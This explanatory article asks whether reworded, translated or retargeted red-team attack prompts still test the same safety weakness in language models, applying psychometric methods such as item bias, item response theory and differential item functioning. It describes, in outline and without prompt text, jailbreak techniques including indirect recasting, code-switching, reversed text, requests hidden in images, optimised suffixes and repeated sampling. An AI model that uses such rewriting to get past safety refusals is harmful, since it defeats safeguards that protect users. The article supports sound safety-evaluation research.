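# Do rewritten red-team prompts still test the same weakness?

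## How attack prompts are rewritten, and how tests for people are adapted

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking an AI model to find inputs that make it behave unsafely. Testers send the model a request that it should refuse, often disguised as role-play or fiction. They usually reuse a successful prompt by rewording it, translating it or trying it in another product. The new version may not test the same weakness as the original, so its result alone can't show whether the developer has fixed that weakness or whether another system shares it. For example, a translation can weaken the harmful part of a request. If the request is put in a picture, a model that can't read the text may get the same score as one that refused.

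Psychologists have worked on a similar problem for decades. When intelligence tests and personality questionnaires are translated, a lower average score in the second language may come from differences between the people tested or from the translation.

A *probe* is an attack prompt used as a test item. A model *refuses* when it declines or deflects the request. A *judge*, which may be a person, a set of rules or another language model, decides whether each response is unsafe, and the *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that draw an unsafe response. Some responses are neither refusals nor unsafe, so a model can refuse less often without giving more unsafe responses. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) had their judge rate refusal and safety separately. When they recast harmful requests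 as indirect or hypothetical questions, refusals by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 71.4% to 61.6%, and its unsafe responses also fell, from 14.9% to 7.3%. The share of responses that were neither refusals nor unsafe therefore rose.

### Kinds of rewriting

Take a harmful request, described only in outline: the user wants a message that would trick an elderly person into revealing a bank password.

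The mildest kind of rewriting keeps the prompt as a typed chat message and changes only its wording or language. Zhou and colleagues made four new versions of each of 370 harmful requests: a paraphrase, produced by translating the request into a distant language and back into English; a Chinese translation; an English sentence with its noun phrases in Chinese (linguists call such mixing code-switching); and an indirect question. They used translation software for the first three and a language model only for the last, because well-behaved models tend to refuse or distort such requests when asked to reword them. *Minionese*, a test set covering 18 languages, adds transliteration (writing a language in another script) and "translationese", the stilted wording typical of translated text. Each type of rewriting in it produced a different pattern of failures, so testers who report only that they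 "translated" a probe omit relevant detail about how they rewrote it.

Retargeting moves the probe to another task or system. The tester might give the same goal to an agent, a model that can operate software, and ask it to send the fraudulent message from an email account. The unsafe outcome is then an action instead of a text. The model also has to find an address, use the email program and complete the task, none of which the chat version required.

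Changing a prompt's modality means sending the request through a different channel. The request might be written inside a picture, next to a typed line asking the model to do what the picture says, or spoken in a recording. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026) separates pictures of text from natural images such as photographs. Its typed questions make sense only together with the picture, so a model has to combine the two before there is anything to refuse. The benchmark was built in English first, then translated with human checks. That order matters because if a probe changes language and channel in one step, it is impossible to tell which change affected the score.

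Testers rewrite prompts for several reasons. Published prompts leak into training data, and a model may learn to refuse a familiar sentence without learning anything more general. When a product changes, for example by adding a voice mode, its developer will want to know whether old findings still apply. Testers also need to cover new languages. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says in its brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety training can degrade outside English, particularly in mixed-language prompts and in languages with little training data. The brief cites a joint exercise, led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, in which participants translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages.

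The last reason for rewriting prompts is coverage. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, between 5% and 13% of the requests, depending on the model, drew a safe response in the original wording and an unsafe one in at least one rewrite. Testers who rewrite for coverage hope to find such differences. However, a rewrite that produces one can be a poor replacement for a leaked probe, because the replacement should behave exactly as the original did.

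### How psychologists adapt a test

Adapting a test means changing whatever has to change for it to measure the same property in a new group, which sometimes requires more than translating the words. For example, one questionnaire on social desirability, the tendency to present oneself in a good light, contains the statement "I never make a long trip without checking the safety of my car". He and van de Vijver (2012), in *Bias and Equivalence in Cross-Cultural Research*, point out that this statement does not apply to most college students in developing countries. Even a perfect translation would not fix that, so whoever adapts the test has to replace the item.

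The usual procedure starts with a forward translation, which a second translator independently translates back into the original language so that the team can compare the two texts. This back-translation catches many errors, but van de Vijver and Tanzer (1997), in *Bias and equivalence in cross-cultural assessment*, describe a problem it would probably miss. An English test asked where a bird with webbed feet is most likely to live. The Swedish version said "swimming feet", which is correct but gives away much of the answer. They think a committee is more likely to notice this, provided that its members know the culture and the psychology as well as both languages. Next, a small group pilots the new version, sometimes thinking aloud, so that the team can hear how people understand each question.

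The new version goes to enough people for a statistical check only after that. The check compares people at the same overall level to see whether each item is equally hard for both groups. Van de Vijver and Tanzer cite a 1981 analysis by Nenty and Dinero, which compared American and Nigerian students on the Cattell Culture Fair Intelligence Test. Nenty and Dinero had to drop 24 of the 46 items because they either showed bias or did not fit the statistical model.

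The International Test Commission, an association that sets standards for psychological testing, began drafting guidelines for adapting tests in 1994 and published a first edition in 2005, according to *International Test Commission guidelines for test adaptation*, a checklist for applying them. The current version, the *ITC Guidelines for Translating and Adapting Tests (Second Edition)* (2017), contains 18 guidelines. Three apply before translation begins, five concern the development of the new version, and four call for empirical evidence that the finished version is reliable, valid and equivalent to the original. The other six cover administration, scoring and interpretation, and documentation. Under these guidelines, producing a good translation is an early stage of the work, but accounts of rewritten attack prompts often describe no later stage.

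### Construct, method and item bias

Psychologists use the word *bias* when a difference in scores does not correspond to a difference in the property the test is meant to measure, which they call the *construct*. This bias is systematic, so repeating the test will not average it out. It also depends on which groups are compared. Van de Vijver and Tanzer note that a test may show bias between Germans and Japanese but none between Germans and Danes. Likewise, a rewritten probe could match its original for one family of models but not for another. Van de Vijver and Tanzer distinguish bias that enters through the construct, the method or single items.

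Construct bias means that the two versions measure different properties, or properties that only partly overlap. In the email agent example above, the chat version tests whether a model is willing to write a deceitful message, while the agent version also tests whether it is competent enough to carry out the task. A model that abandons the task halfway because it is not competent enough therefore gets a good safety score.

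Adolescents in Singapore scored extremely high on a "Lie" scale meant to catch people who describe themselves too favourably. One item asked whether they drop waste paper when there is no basket handy. Singapore has heavy fines for littering, so an honest "no" is unremarkable there, and the scale was picking up social conformity. A model's refusal can be just as ambiguous. Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) tested models with *ROK-FORTRESS*, a set of security-related attack prompts in English and Korean. They found that models gave less harmful content in Korean, and suggest that the models may treat the Korean language itself as a sign of risk, which would be different from recognising a harmful request. Every attack prompt has a harmless twin with similar keywords, which allows a partial check, because a model that also refuses the twin is reacting to something other than the harm.

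Method bias comes from the way testers deliver or score a test, and it tends to shift all the scores together. In one experiment, Scottish and Zambian children sorted miniature models of animals and vehicles equally well, but the Scottish children did better with photographs of the same models. Photographs were more familiar to the Scottish children, so the gap did not reflect a difference in sorting ability. Similar bias can arise in probes when an image is too small to read, a length limit cuts off responses in one language sooner than in another, or a judge is less reliable outside English.

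Method bias can also come from the sample, because groups of people differ in schooling, motivation and experience with tests. Red-teamers have an advantage here because they can give the same model both versions, using a fresh session so that it has no memory of the first. Psychologists get closest to this by testing bilingual volunteers. Both approaches need caution, because bilinguals and models are rarely equally strong in two languages.

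Item bias affects individual questions, as with the bird's swimming feet. A translated probe may name the harmful purpose more bluntly than the original, which makes it easier to refuse. It may also blur a key term, so that even a compliant model returns nothing useful. Replacing names can also introduce item bias. In one set of prompts, Lee and colleagues' translators replaced Groom Lake, an American military site, with South Korea's Anheung Test Site. The substitution is sensible, but much more has been written about Groom Lake, and a model can only disclose what it has learned. The two prompts could therefore differ in difficulty even if the model refuses both equally often.

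Careful review can establish that a rewritten prompt kept the content of the original. Zhou and colleagues had their judge rate whether each new version kept the original's harmful intent, then repeated their analysis with only the versions that passed. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of requests that drew an unsafe response in at least one form went from 27.8% to 25.9%, and for two other models it did not change. Nearly all the variation between wordings therefore remained among prompts that a reviewer would call equivalent. But review cannot establish whether two prompts are equally hard for equally safe models, because that depends on how the models respond.

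### Translated, adapted and natively written safety prompts

Van de Vijver and Tanzer describe three ways to take an existing test into a new language, and each limits how scores can be compared. A literal translation keeps every item. It is the only option that allows a direct comparison of total scores, and only if there is no bias of any kind. An adaptation changes some items, so a comparison must use the items both versions share or statistical models that can link non-identical versions. Assembly means writing what is practically a new test, which suits the local culture best but rules out numerical comparison. Local validity and comparability across cultures can be incompatible goals, as He and van de Vijver acknowledge, and multilingual safety tests face the same trade-off.

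*LLMs Lost in Translation* (Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2024) presents M-ALERT, which is close to a pure translation of an English test set. It has 15,000 prompts in each of English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. The team first tried translating with general language models, but these often answered in English or responded to the prompt instead of translating it. The team then ran three dedicated translation systems, kept the output with the best automatic quality score, and discarded a prompt when all three outputs scored below a threshold. They checked the translations with a second quality measure and human reviewers. They also used only languages that their automated judge could handle, which was a sensible precaution against method bias.

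Every prompt has a counterpart in the other languages, so differences are easy to find. On prompts about tax crime, Meta's Llama 3 8B responded safely 93% to 99% of the time in German, Spanish and French, but 68% of the time in Italian. Friedrich and colleagues treat such gaps as inconsistencies in the model's safety. They may well be right, but a gap confined to one category in one language could also come from the Italian wording or from the judge, and we can't identify the cause from the translation quality scores.

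*LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) contains 45,000 items in 12 languages. Some are translations of English prompts. Others are "transcreated", meaning that the translation also moves the scenario into the local culture. The rest are native material, much of it from online forums and social media. For the transcreated items, a language model or Google Translate produced a draft, which was then scored against requirements such as keeping the harmful intent. A language model revised the weak drafts, and people reviewed the result. In samples that the team inspected, plain machine translation had an error rate of 71% in Bengali and 36% in Malay. The full process reduced these to 12% and 3%. These results suggest that translation-only tests in less common languages deserve some suspicion unless their makers report a similar check.

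The argument for native material is that people do not express harmful ideas in translated English. Ning and colleagues cite earlier work in which native text was more toxic and more varied than translations. But native prompts make it harder to compare results across languages. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) observe in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* that only a fraction of LinguaSafe's prompts are natively written, and that these have no matched counterparts in other languages. On LinguaSafe's vulnerability score, where higher means less safe, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet received about 6 in Thai and 28 in Hungarian. Some of that gap may come from the model, and some from the prompts, which partly differ between the two languages.

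Most test makers have chosen translation. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, a review of 37 benchmarks published between 2019 and 2026, lists reliance on translated English prompts as a recurring pattern in the field. Translation is cheaper, and scores may still be comparable, but it cannot separate the effect of language from that of place.

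For 670 of the 1,235 tasks in ROK-FORTRESS, Lee and colleagues prepared four versions, combining English or Korean with an American or Korean setting. Native Korean speakers identified the names and institutions tied to the United States, translated the prompt, replaced those references with Korean equivalents, and translated the result back into English as a check. When a prompt hid its request in reversed text, they decoded the text, translated it and reversed it again to keep the request hidden. In some models, switching to Korean reduced harmful responses, but using a Korean setting partly offset that reduction. Testing those models only with translated American scenarios would therefore have overstated how cautious they are with a Korean user asking about Korea.

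## What it means statistically for two versions to measure the same thing

In the statistical sense, two versions of a probe measure the same thing if equally safe models respond alike to both. Psychologists call this condition *measurement invariance*:

P(safe | θ, version) = P(safe | θ)

Here θ (theta) is a model's *safety level*, its general tendency to respond safely, and the bar means "given". Once we know a model's safety level, knowing which version it received should not help us predict its response. Testers can't observe θ directly, so they have to estimate it from responses to many probes, which requires a formula linking θ to those responses.

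### The two-parameter model

Item response theory, a family of statistical models that psychologists developed for exams and questionnaires, supplies such formulas. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, apply it by treating language models as test-takers, prompts as questions and safe responses as correct answers. They use the two-parameter version:

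P(safe) = σ(a(θ − b))

P(safe) is the probability that a particular model responds safely to a particular probe, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. It maps 0 to 0.5, large positive numbers to values near 1, and large negative numbers to values near 0.

The other two symbols describe the probe. Its *difficulty*, b, is the safety level at which a model has an even chance of responding safely. A more effective attack has a higher b, because only safer models withstand it. Its *discrimination*, a, is how sharply the probe separates safer models from less safe ones. If a is high, a small increase in θ around b takes a model from usually failing to usually passing. If a is low, the probability of a safe response rises slowly with θ, so the response is weak evidence of how safe the model is.

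A model's expected attack success rate is the average of 1 − P(safe) across the probes in a set. It depends on the model's safety level and on the difficulty and discrimination of every probe, so two sets can produce the same rate for different reasons.

### Equal attack success rates can hide a difference

Suppose testers try a probe on equal numbers of safer models (θ = 1) and less safe models (θ = −1). The table gives the probability of a safe response to the original probe and to two possible rewrites.

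| Version | Safer models (θ = 1) | Less safe models (θ = −1) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (a = 1.5, b = 0) | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Rewrite with lower discrimination (a = 0.5, b = 0) | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Rewrite with higher difficulty (a = 1.5, b = 1) | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.27 |

The original and the first rewrite both have an ASR of 50%, but the gap between safer and less safe models is 64 percentage points on the original and 24 on the rewrite. A tester who looks only at the ASR would miss this difference and call the two versions equivalent. The result also depends on which models are tested. Rewriting the probe would appear to raise the ASR from 18% to 38% if the tester had only safer models, and to lower it from 82% to 62% if the tester had only less safe ones.

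*Differential item functioning* (DIF) is a difference between versions that remains after accounting for safety level. When *a* changes, as in the first rewrite, the size of the difference depends on θ, and the DIF is *non-uniform*. We might expect this when the rewrite makes the outcome depend on something unrelated to safety, such as whether a model can read a blurred picture.

In the second rewrite only b changes, which makes the DIF *uniform*. The ASR rises from 50% to 73%, and the odds of a safe response (the chance of a safe response divided by the chance of an unsafe one) fall by the same factor, about 4.5, for both kinds of model. This rewrite may well measure the same weakness as the original, just as a hard sum and an easy sum can both measure arithmetic. A tester could use it to replace a leaked probe after correcting for the higher difficulty, but comparing the raw ASRs would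 be a mistake. Equal discrimination doesn't prove that the two versions measure the same construct, because a probe can separate the same models equally well by measuring another property that correlates with safety.

### Configural, metric and scalar invariance

Psychologists who work with questionnaires usually describe the same problem in terms of factor analysis, a method for finding the few underlying properties that explain answers to many questions. Each question has a *loading*, which is how strongly the answers follow the property, and an *intercept*, which is the expected answer from someone at a fixed reference level of the property. Loadings correspond to discriminations. When the answers are categories, thresholds replace intercepts and are related to difficulties, as Wallin and Huang (2026) explain in *Differential Item Functioning*, a review of the statistical methods.

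Invariance comes in levels. *Configural* invariance means the same questions group under the same properties in both versions. *Metric* invariance adds equal loadings, so non-uniform DIF violates it. *Scalar* invariance adds equal intercepts, so uniform DIF alone violates it. Comparing average scores between versions requires scalar invariance, and so does comparing ASRs, because an ASR is an average.

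A Chinese adaptation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale, released in October 2026, shows how the checks work with people. The scale's ten statements, such as "The system understood my goals", cover two properties: emotional responsiveness, and understanding and trust. In *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale*, Schmidmaier, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used translators, software and two panels of bilingual researchers to prepare the Chinese text. They then compared 200 Chinese speakers with 200 people who had taken the English version. Each participant watched a video of one of four systems, two designed to seem empathic and two not, and rated that system on sliders from 0 to 100.

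The team fitted three increasingly strict models and judged them mainly by the comparative fit index (CFI), where 1 is best, and the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), where 0 is best. The configural model had a CFI of .974 and an RMSEA of .082, slightly above the usual limit of .08. Requiring equal loadings changed these to .971 and .081, and requiring equal intercepts as well changed them to .964 and .086. The Chinese scale passes at both steps under a common rule, which accepts a stricter model if CFI falls by no more than .010 and RMSEA rises by no more than .015. *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder* (2025), a study of problematic AI use, applies the same rule.

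It would fail an ordinary significance test, which is stricter. The chi-squared statistic, which measures misfit, rose by 16.98 at the metric step and 32.82 at the scalar step, each with 8 degrees of freedom. Both rises exceed about 15.5, the threshold for significance at the 5% level. Researchers tend to prefer the more lenient rule because chi-squared detects trivial differences in large samples. Still, "invariant" here means that the differences were small enough to ignore by convention.

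The two samples rated the empathic systems about equally, but the Chinese sample rated the others much higher, with medians up to 52 points higher on emotional responsiveness. Schmidmaier and colleagues suggest that Chinese participants may interpret a lack of empathy differently. They also note that Chinese respondents tend to avoid the extreme "disagree" end of a scale, and that the two samples came from different recruitment companies. The fit figures were good enough to pass, but they don't show which of these explanations is right.

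### The Mantel-Haenszel test

Estimating a and b takes responses from many models. The Mantel-Haenszel procedure is simpler. It sorts test-takers into groups of similar ability, usually by total score, and compares the versions within each group. *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure* (Holland and Thayer, 1986) examines its use as a check on test items.

Suppose a tester sorts models into a safer group and a less safe group, and collects 100 responses to each version from each group.

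| Group | Original: safe, unsafe | Rewrite: safe, unsafe | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer models | 90, 10 | 80, 20 | 2.25 |
| Less safe models | 50, 50 | 30, 70 | 2.33 |

Among the safer models, the odds of a safe response are 90 to 10, or 9, on the original and 80 to 20, or 4, on the rewrite. Dividing 9 by 4 gives an odds ratio of 2.25. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference between the versions.

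To pool the groups, the tester multiplies the number of safe responses to the original by the number of unsafe responses to the rewrite for each group, then divides by the group's total number of responses. This gives 90 × 20 / 200 = 9 for the safer models and 50 × 70 / 200 = 17.5 for the others, or 26.5 in total. The same calculation with unsafe responses to the original and safe responses to the rewrite gives 4 and 7.5, or 11.5 in total. The pooled odds ratio is 26.5 / 11.5, about 2.30.

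Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation behind many admissions tests, converts this number to its "delta" scale by taking the natural logarithm and multiplying by −2.35. The result here is about −1.96, where the minus sign means that the rewrite is harder to respond to safely. *A DIF Primer* (Zieky, 2003) sets out ETS's three classes of items. Class A contains items whose absolute value on this scale is below 1.0 or not significantly different from zero. Class C contains items whose absolute value is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1.0. All other items are class B. ETS test assemblers prefer A items and may use B items where necessary. They may use a C item only if the test needs it, and they must document why.

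The rewritten probe, at −1.96, is well past 1.5 in magnitude but only just qualifies for class C, which also requires it to be significantly beyond 1.0. Its standard error is about 0.57, so it lies 1.70 standard errors beyond 1.0, just over the 1.645 needed for a one-sided test at the 5% level. With half as many responses and the same percentages, the probe would drop to class B. The class therefore depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the difference.

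The procedure can also miss a difference that reverses direction between safer and less safe models. In the earlier example where discrimination fell from 1.5 to 0.5, the odds ratio is about 2.72 among the safer models and 0.37 among the less safe ones. These cancel, giving a pooled odds ratio of 1 and putting the probe in class A. Wallin and Huang note that the method suits roughly uniform differences. To detect differences that aren't uniform, an analyst can use logistic regression with a term that lets the difference vary with the total score. Penfield (2003), in *Applying the Breslow-Day Test of Trend in Odds Ratio Heterogeneity*, combined Mantel-Haenszel with a test for whether the odds ratio changes steadily across groups, and the combination performed well in simulations.

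ETS's thresholds may not suit safety probes. When Zhang and colleagues applied them to translated attack prompts, nearly everything fell into class C. They attribute this to the thresholds being designed for small differences. In about a third of the prompt and language combinations, the procedure produced no usable number because some groups had too few responses of one kind, or none.

Even a reliable class C result needs interpretation. In Zieky's example, a licensing exam for nurses includes a question about breast cancer that women may find easier than equally able men do. The question is fair because every nurse should know the answer, but it might be unfair in a test of general knowledge. Similarly, a rewritten probe may be harder to resist because safety training doesn't extend to indirect wording, which is a real finding about the model. Or it may only seem harder to resist because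 the judge misreads the responses, so someone has to read them to determine which explanation is right.

### Giving the same model both versions

ETS compares separate groups of people, such as men and women, so one group's answers are independent of the other's. The ordinary Mantel-Haenszel test assumes this independence. Red-teamers who give both versions of a prompt to the same models violate that assumption, so they need a different test.

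Among the safer models above, safe responses fell from 90 to 80 out of 100. Suppose that the 100 responses to each version came from the same 100 models, each tested once on each version. Ten models could have switched from safe to unsafe and none the other way, or twenty could have switched from safe to unsafe and ten from unsafe to safe. Both patterns give the same totals, but the first is much stronger evidence that the rewrite is harder. A paired test, such as McNemar's, distinguishes them because it uses the switches.

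Ignoring the pairing usually makes a difference look less certain than it is, while counting near-copies as separate models makes it look more certain. Zhang and colleagues tested 61 configurations, which were 16 base models run at several randomness settings. The estimated safety levels of two configurations of the same model differed by 0.04 on average, compared with 0.47 for configurations of different models with similar ASRs. The 61 configurations therefore provided much less independent information than 61 different models would have. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues refitted with one configuration per base model, and their main findings held.

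Putting both versions into one test creates another complication. Item response models assume *local independence*, which *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains informally as two items varying together only because stronger test-takers do better on both. Starting a fresh session for each prompt doesn't guarantee this. A probe and its translation make the same harmful request, so a model whose developer trained it heavily on that topic will tend to pass both, whatever its general safety level. If an analyst counts the two results as separate evidence about θ, the estimate will look more precise than it is.

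### The anchor problem

Suppose every probe in a test becomes harder by the same amount, c, when someone translates it into Korean. Each b becomes b + c, and the formula becomes:

P(safe) = σ(a(θ − (b + c))) = σ(a((θ − c) − b))

The middle expression describes harder probes and unchanged models, while the last describes unchanged probes and models whose safety level is lower by c in Korean. The two expressions give identical probabilities for every response, so no amount of data of this kind can distinguish them.

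Giving the same models both versions does not solve this. A model keeps the same weights when the language changes, but its tendency to respond safely, which θ measures, may well be different in Korean. Researchers therefore have to choose whether to attribute differences between languages to the models, the questions or both. *The Masked Advantage* (2026), a study of what models know about different cultures, lets each model have a separate ability in each language and keeps question difficulty fixed, so any difference between languages counts as a difference in the model by construction. Zhang and colleagues include both a general difficulty for each language and an adjustment for each model in that language, so they need further assumptions to separate the two.

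The choice matters to a tester who wants to know whether a translated probe is a fair replacement for the original, or whether the model's safety training is weaker in Korean. It hardly matters, for example, to a company that only wants to know how often its product gives Korean users harmful answers, which it can read from the Korean ASR.

The usual solution is to find *anchor items*, which the analyst assumes behave the same in both versions. If an anchor's difficulty doesn't change, any change in the responses to it must come from the models, and this fixes the scale for the other items. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) uses anchors to compare other languages with English on mathematics and general knowledge benchmarks, so it doesn't have to assume models are equally able in every language.

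A badly chosen anchor distorts the estimated shifts of the other items and the estimated difference in ability between groups. In Wallin and Huang's numerical example, five items have equal discrimination. Three are unaffected by the change of version, and the other two become easier by 0.6 and 0.8 in log odds (the natural logarithm of the odds). Suppose an analyst wrongly picks the last item as the anchor, which sets its shift to zero. The three unaffected items then appear to have become harder by 0.8, the fourth appears harder by 0.2, and the second group appears more able by 0.8. The model fits the data exactly as well as it would with a correct anchor. Only the differences between the items' shifts are unaffected by the error. With either anchor, the fifth item became easier relative to the fourth by 0.2.

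Without anchors known in advance, analysts have to look for them in the data. One approach, purification, starts by treating every item as an anchor, removes those that show DIF, and repeats until the set stops changing. This is circular because each round uses the current anchors to test for DIF, then uses the results to choose the next anchors. Wallin and Huang point out that the set may still be wrong when it stops changing. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) adds that the outcome can depend on the search's starting point, and that later significance tests may have higher error rates than their stated levels because they ignore the uncertainty in the search.

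An analyst can resolve this by assuming that few items are affected. *DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items* (2023) calls the problem ill-posed without some such assumption. In the five-item example, the analyst could choose the scale that minimizes the sum of the absolute shifts, which sets the median shift to zero. This gives the right answer because three of the five items are unaffected. If three had shifted by 0.8, an analyst using the same rule would have classified those three as unaffected and the other two as shifted.

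Zhang and colleagues ran into these difficulties with real attack prompts. They first set aside prompts that nearly every model passed or failed. Purification left them with no anchors, because a prompt that behaved consistently in one language often did not in another. Instead they ranked the prompts by a DIF statistic, chose the 40 with the lowest values, and allowed those 40 to vary slightly between languages. To check the method, they simulated data in which they knew which prompts had shifted. When half the prompts had shifted, equally often in either direction, only 4% of the chosen anchors were prompts that had shifted. When half had shifted in the same direction, 60% were, more than the 50% expected from choosing at random.

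That failure matters for rewritten probes because method bias tends to shift every item in the same direction. Anchor methods work best when only a few translations went wrong. To detect a shift common to all items, testers need evidence from outside the probes, such as whether the models can carry out harmless requests in the same form, or whether human judges agree with the automated judge. For a set paraphrased within a single language, testers can more simply leave some probes unchanged and use those as anchors.

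### Do methods developed for people fit language models?

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object to giving AI systems psychological tests designed for people. They compare it to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where the device may show a number even though the robot has no pulse. They argue that the designers of a psychological test chose its questions and worked out what its scores mean using a particular human population, so the scores may not mean the same thing for a language model.

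Sühr and colleagues give the example of a personality statement about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things, which is supposed to reflect open-mindedness. In a human sample its loading is .60, so open-mindedness explains about 36% of the variation in the answers. When they gave the questionnaire to OpenAI's GPT-4 100 times, the loading was .25, or about 6%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they treated repeated runs of one model as a population. Differences between runs are mostly random, so we wouldn't expect a stable trait to explain much of them. They acknowledge that the approach is disputable.

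Evidence from many models supports the same conclusion, however. *GYROval* (2026) describes work by Meyer and colleagues, who gave 29 psychological questionnaires to 56 models. Many questionnaires include reversed statements, so someone who agrees with "I am talkative" should disagree with "I am quiet". Scores on the two kinds of statement correlated negatively in people (−.69 to −.82) but positively in models (+.61 to +.81). The models largely agreed or disagreed regardless of content, and this kind of response bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation in their answers, compared with 9% to 16% in people.

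These results are a good reason to distrust personality scores for language models, but they bear less directly on safety probes. A tester who fits the two-parameter model to attack prompts takes the formula from psychology but estimates every a and b from language models' responses rather than human scores. The outcome is also the language model's behavior rather than its description of itself. Sühr and colleagues recommend testing for measurement invariance and want researchers to develop tests specifically for AI.

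Two of their points do apply to safety probes. First, invariance may fail between language models too. Training a model on legal questions raises its score on a general benchmark without making it more intelligent. Similarly, training a model on leaked probes makes those probes easier for that model alone. Second, it is unclear what population the test-takers represent. Sühr and colleagues note that about 4,500 models appear on one public leaderboard, but many derive from a few base models.

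The best reply to the objection is that fit can be tested. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected responses from 192 models to eight safety benchmarks with more than 5,000 items. A simpler formula, in which every item has the same discrimination, failed on all eight benchmarks. Adding a third parameter, for safe responses that happen by luck, improved one measure of fit on only one benchmark. A fourth, for occasional slips by very safe models, helped on none. Two parameters therefore seem a reasonable choice, but the comparison only shows that the two-parameter formula is better than similar formulas. All of them could still describe the data poorly.

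The assumption of a single θ is less well supported. Across the eight benchmarks, one underlying property explained 47% of the variation between models and fitted very poorly (RMSEA 0.32). Three properties, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77% and fitted much better. Models that scored well on refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful, so such tests partly measure a general readiness to refuse.

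Zhang and colleagues found one dominant property in their data, probably because they used only harmful requests. A single θ may therefore be adequate for a narrow set of probes but misleading for a broad one. Zieky describes the same effect in school tests. If a mathematics test is mostly algebra, matching students by total score matches them on algebra, and the few geometry questions can show DIF even when those questions have nothing wrong with them.

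The number of models is a harder limit. Human tests typically have thousands of test-takers, while safety studies have many more items than models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves, fitted the formula to each, and checked whether the 25 most discriminating items in one half still discriminated well in the other. On AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, those items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination. This rose to 68% after the team added statistical assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards typical values. A red team with five or ten models cannot expect to estimate the discrimination (a) of a single rewritten probe precisely, so it would struggle to detect non-equivalence that leaves the ASR unchanged.

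## Errors in scoring that look like changes in the model

All the statistical methods above use a record of which responses were safe. That record depends on how many times testers try each request and which judge they use. If either choice affects the two versions of a probe differently, their scores will differ even when the model is equally safe on both.

### What an attack success rate estimates

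*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares red-teaming with a clinical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new drug survive for three years, against 40% on the standard treatment. Doctors want to know what the results imply for future patients, so they treat the two percentages as estimates for a wider population. The comparison would be worthless if one percentage measured three-year survival and the other measured two-year survival.

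An ASR is also an estimate. The quantity it estimates depends on the range of harmful goals the tester cares about, the criterion for success, and the test conditions, such as the model's settings and the attacker's resources. In practice, a list of prompts stands in for the goals and a judge stands in for the criterion. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that testers can meaningfully compare two ASRs if the quantities they estimate are comparable and each estimate is accurate.

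Testers can easily change the goals by accident when rewriting a probe set. For example, a tester who drops prompts that translate badly from the translated set, but keeps them in the original, is no longer testing the same goals in both languages.

The original prompts may also be poor examples of harmful requests. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier evaluation, one of which asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they considered only one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. If a rewrite made such a prompt's purpose sound more sinister, the model might start refusing it. The ASR would fall because the question had become harmful, so the drop would not be evidence about the weakness the original was supposed to test.

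### More tries look like a stronger attack

Many ASRs count a request as a success if any one of several tries succeeds. If each try has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K tries is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.01 and K = 392, this is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%.

The paper that introduced Generation Exploitation, an attack that only changes a model's sampling settings, reported an attack success rate of 89% for it and 31% for Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which adds an optimised string of characters to the prompt. But the 89% was based on 392 responses per request, from which a scoring model's top-rated response was picked, while the 31% was based on one response per request. These figures therefore don't show which attack is more effective.

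To test how much repetition achieves without any attack, Chouldechova and colleagues gave the 160 unmodified prompts to Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat and sampled 50 responses to each. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the prompts. The earlier evaluation had reported 31% for the same prompts with one response each, and 88% for its best attack. The two evaluations used different judges, so 83% and 88% are only roughly comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues also set the temperature, which controls how random the responses are, to an unusually high 2.0.

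Sampling more responses per request can raise the measured success rate at ordinary settings too. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 responses from Llama 2 7B to each of 50 unmodified requests, at a temperature of 0.8. With one response per request, none of their three judges had counted any successes. With 100, even the judge that reported the fewest successes counted at least one for half of the requests, and the researchers estimated the share at about 42% from their own informal reading. A tester who tried the original once and a rewrite 100 times could therefore find a large difference even if the rewriting had no effect.

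Giving both versions the same number of tries doesn't entirely solve the problem. Suppose 20 of 100 requests always succeed in the original wording and the other 80 never do, while every request in the rewrite has a 20% chance of succeeding on each try. Both versions have an expected ASR of 20% with one try per request, but with ten tries the original stays at 20% and the rewrite reaches 89%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a similar effect when they varied the temperature. Except at the highest temperatures, the ASR for one try stayed near 20%, but the ASR for 49 tries rose because more prompts had a small chance of succeeding. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) reports that the ranking of attacks can change between one try and many for the same reason. Testers should therefore report results for several numbers of tries.

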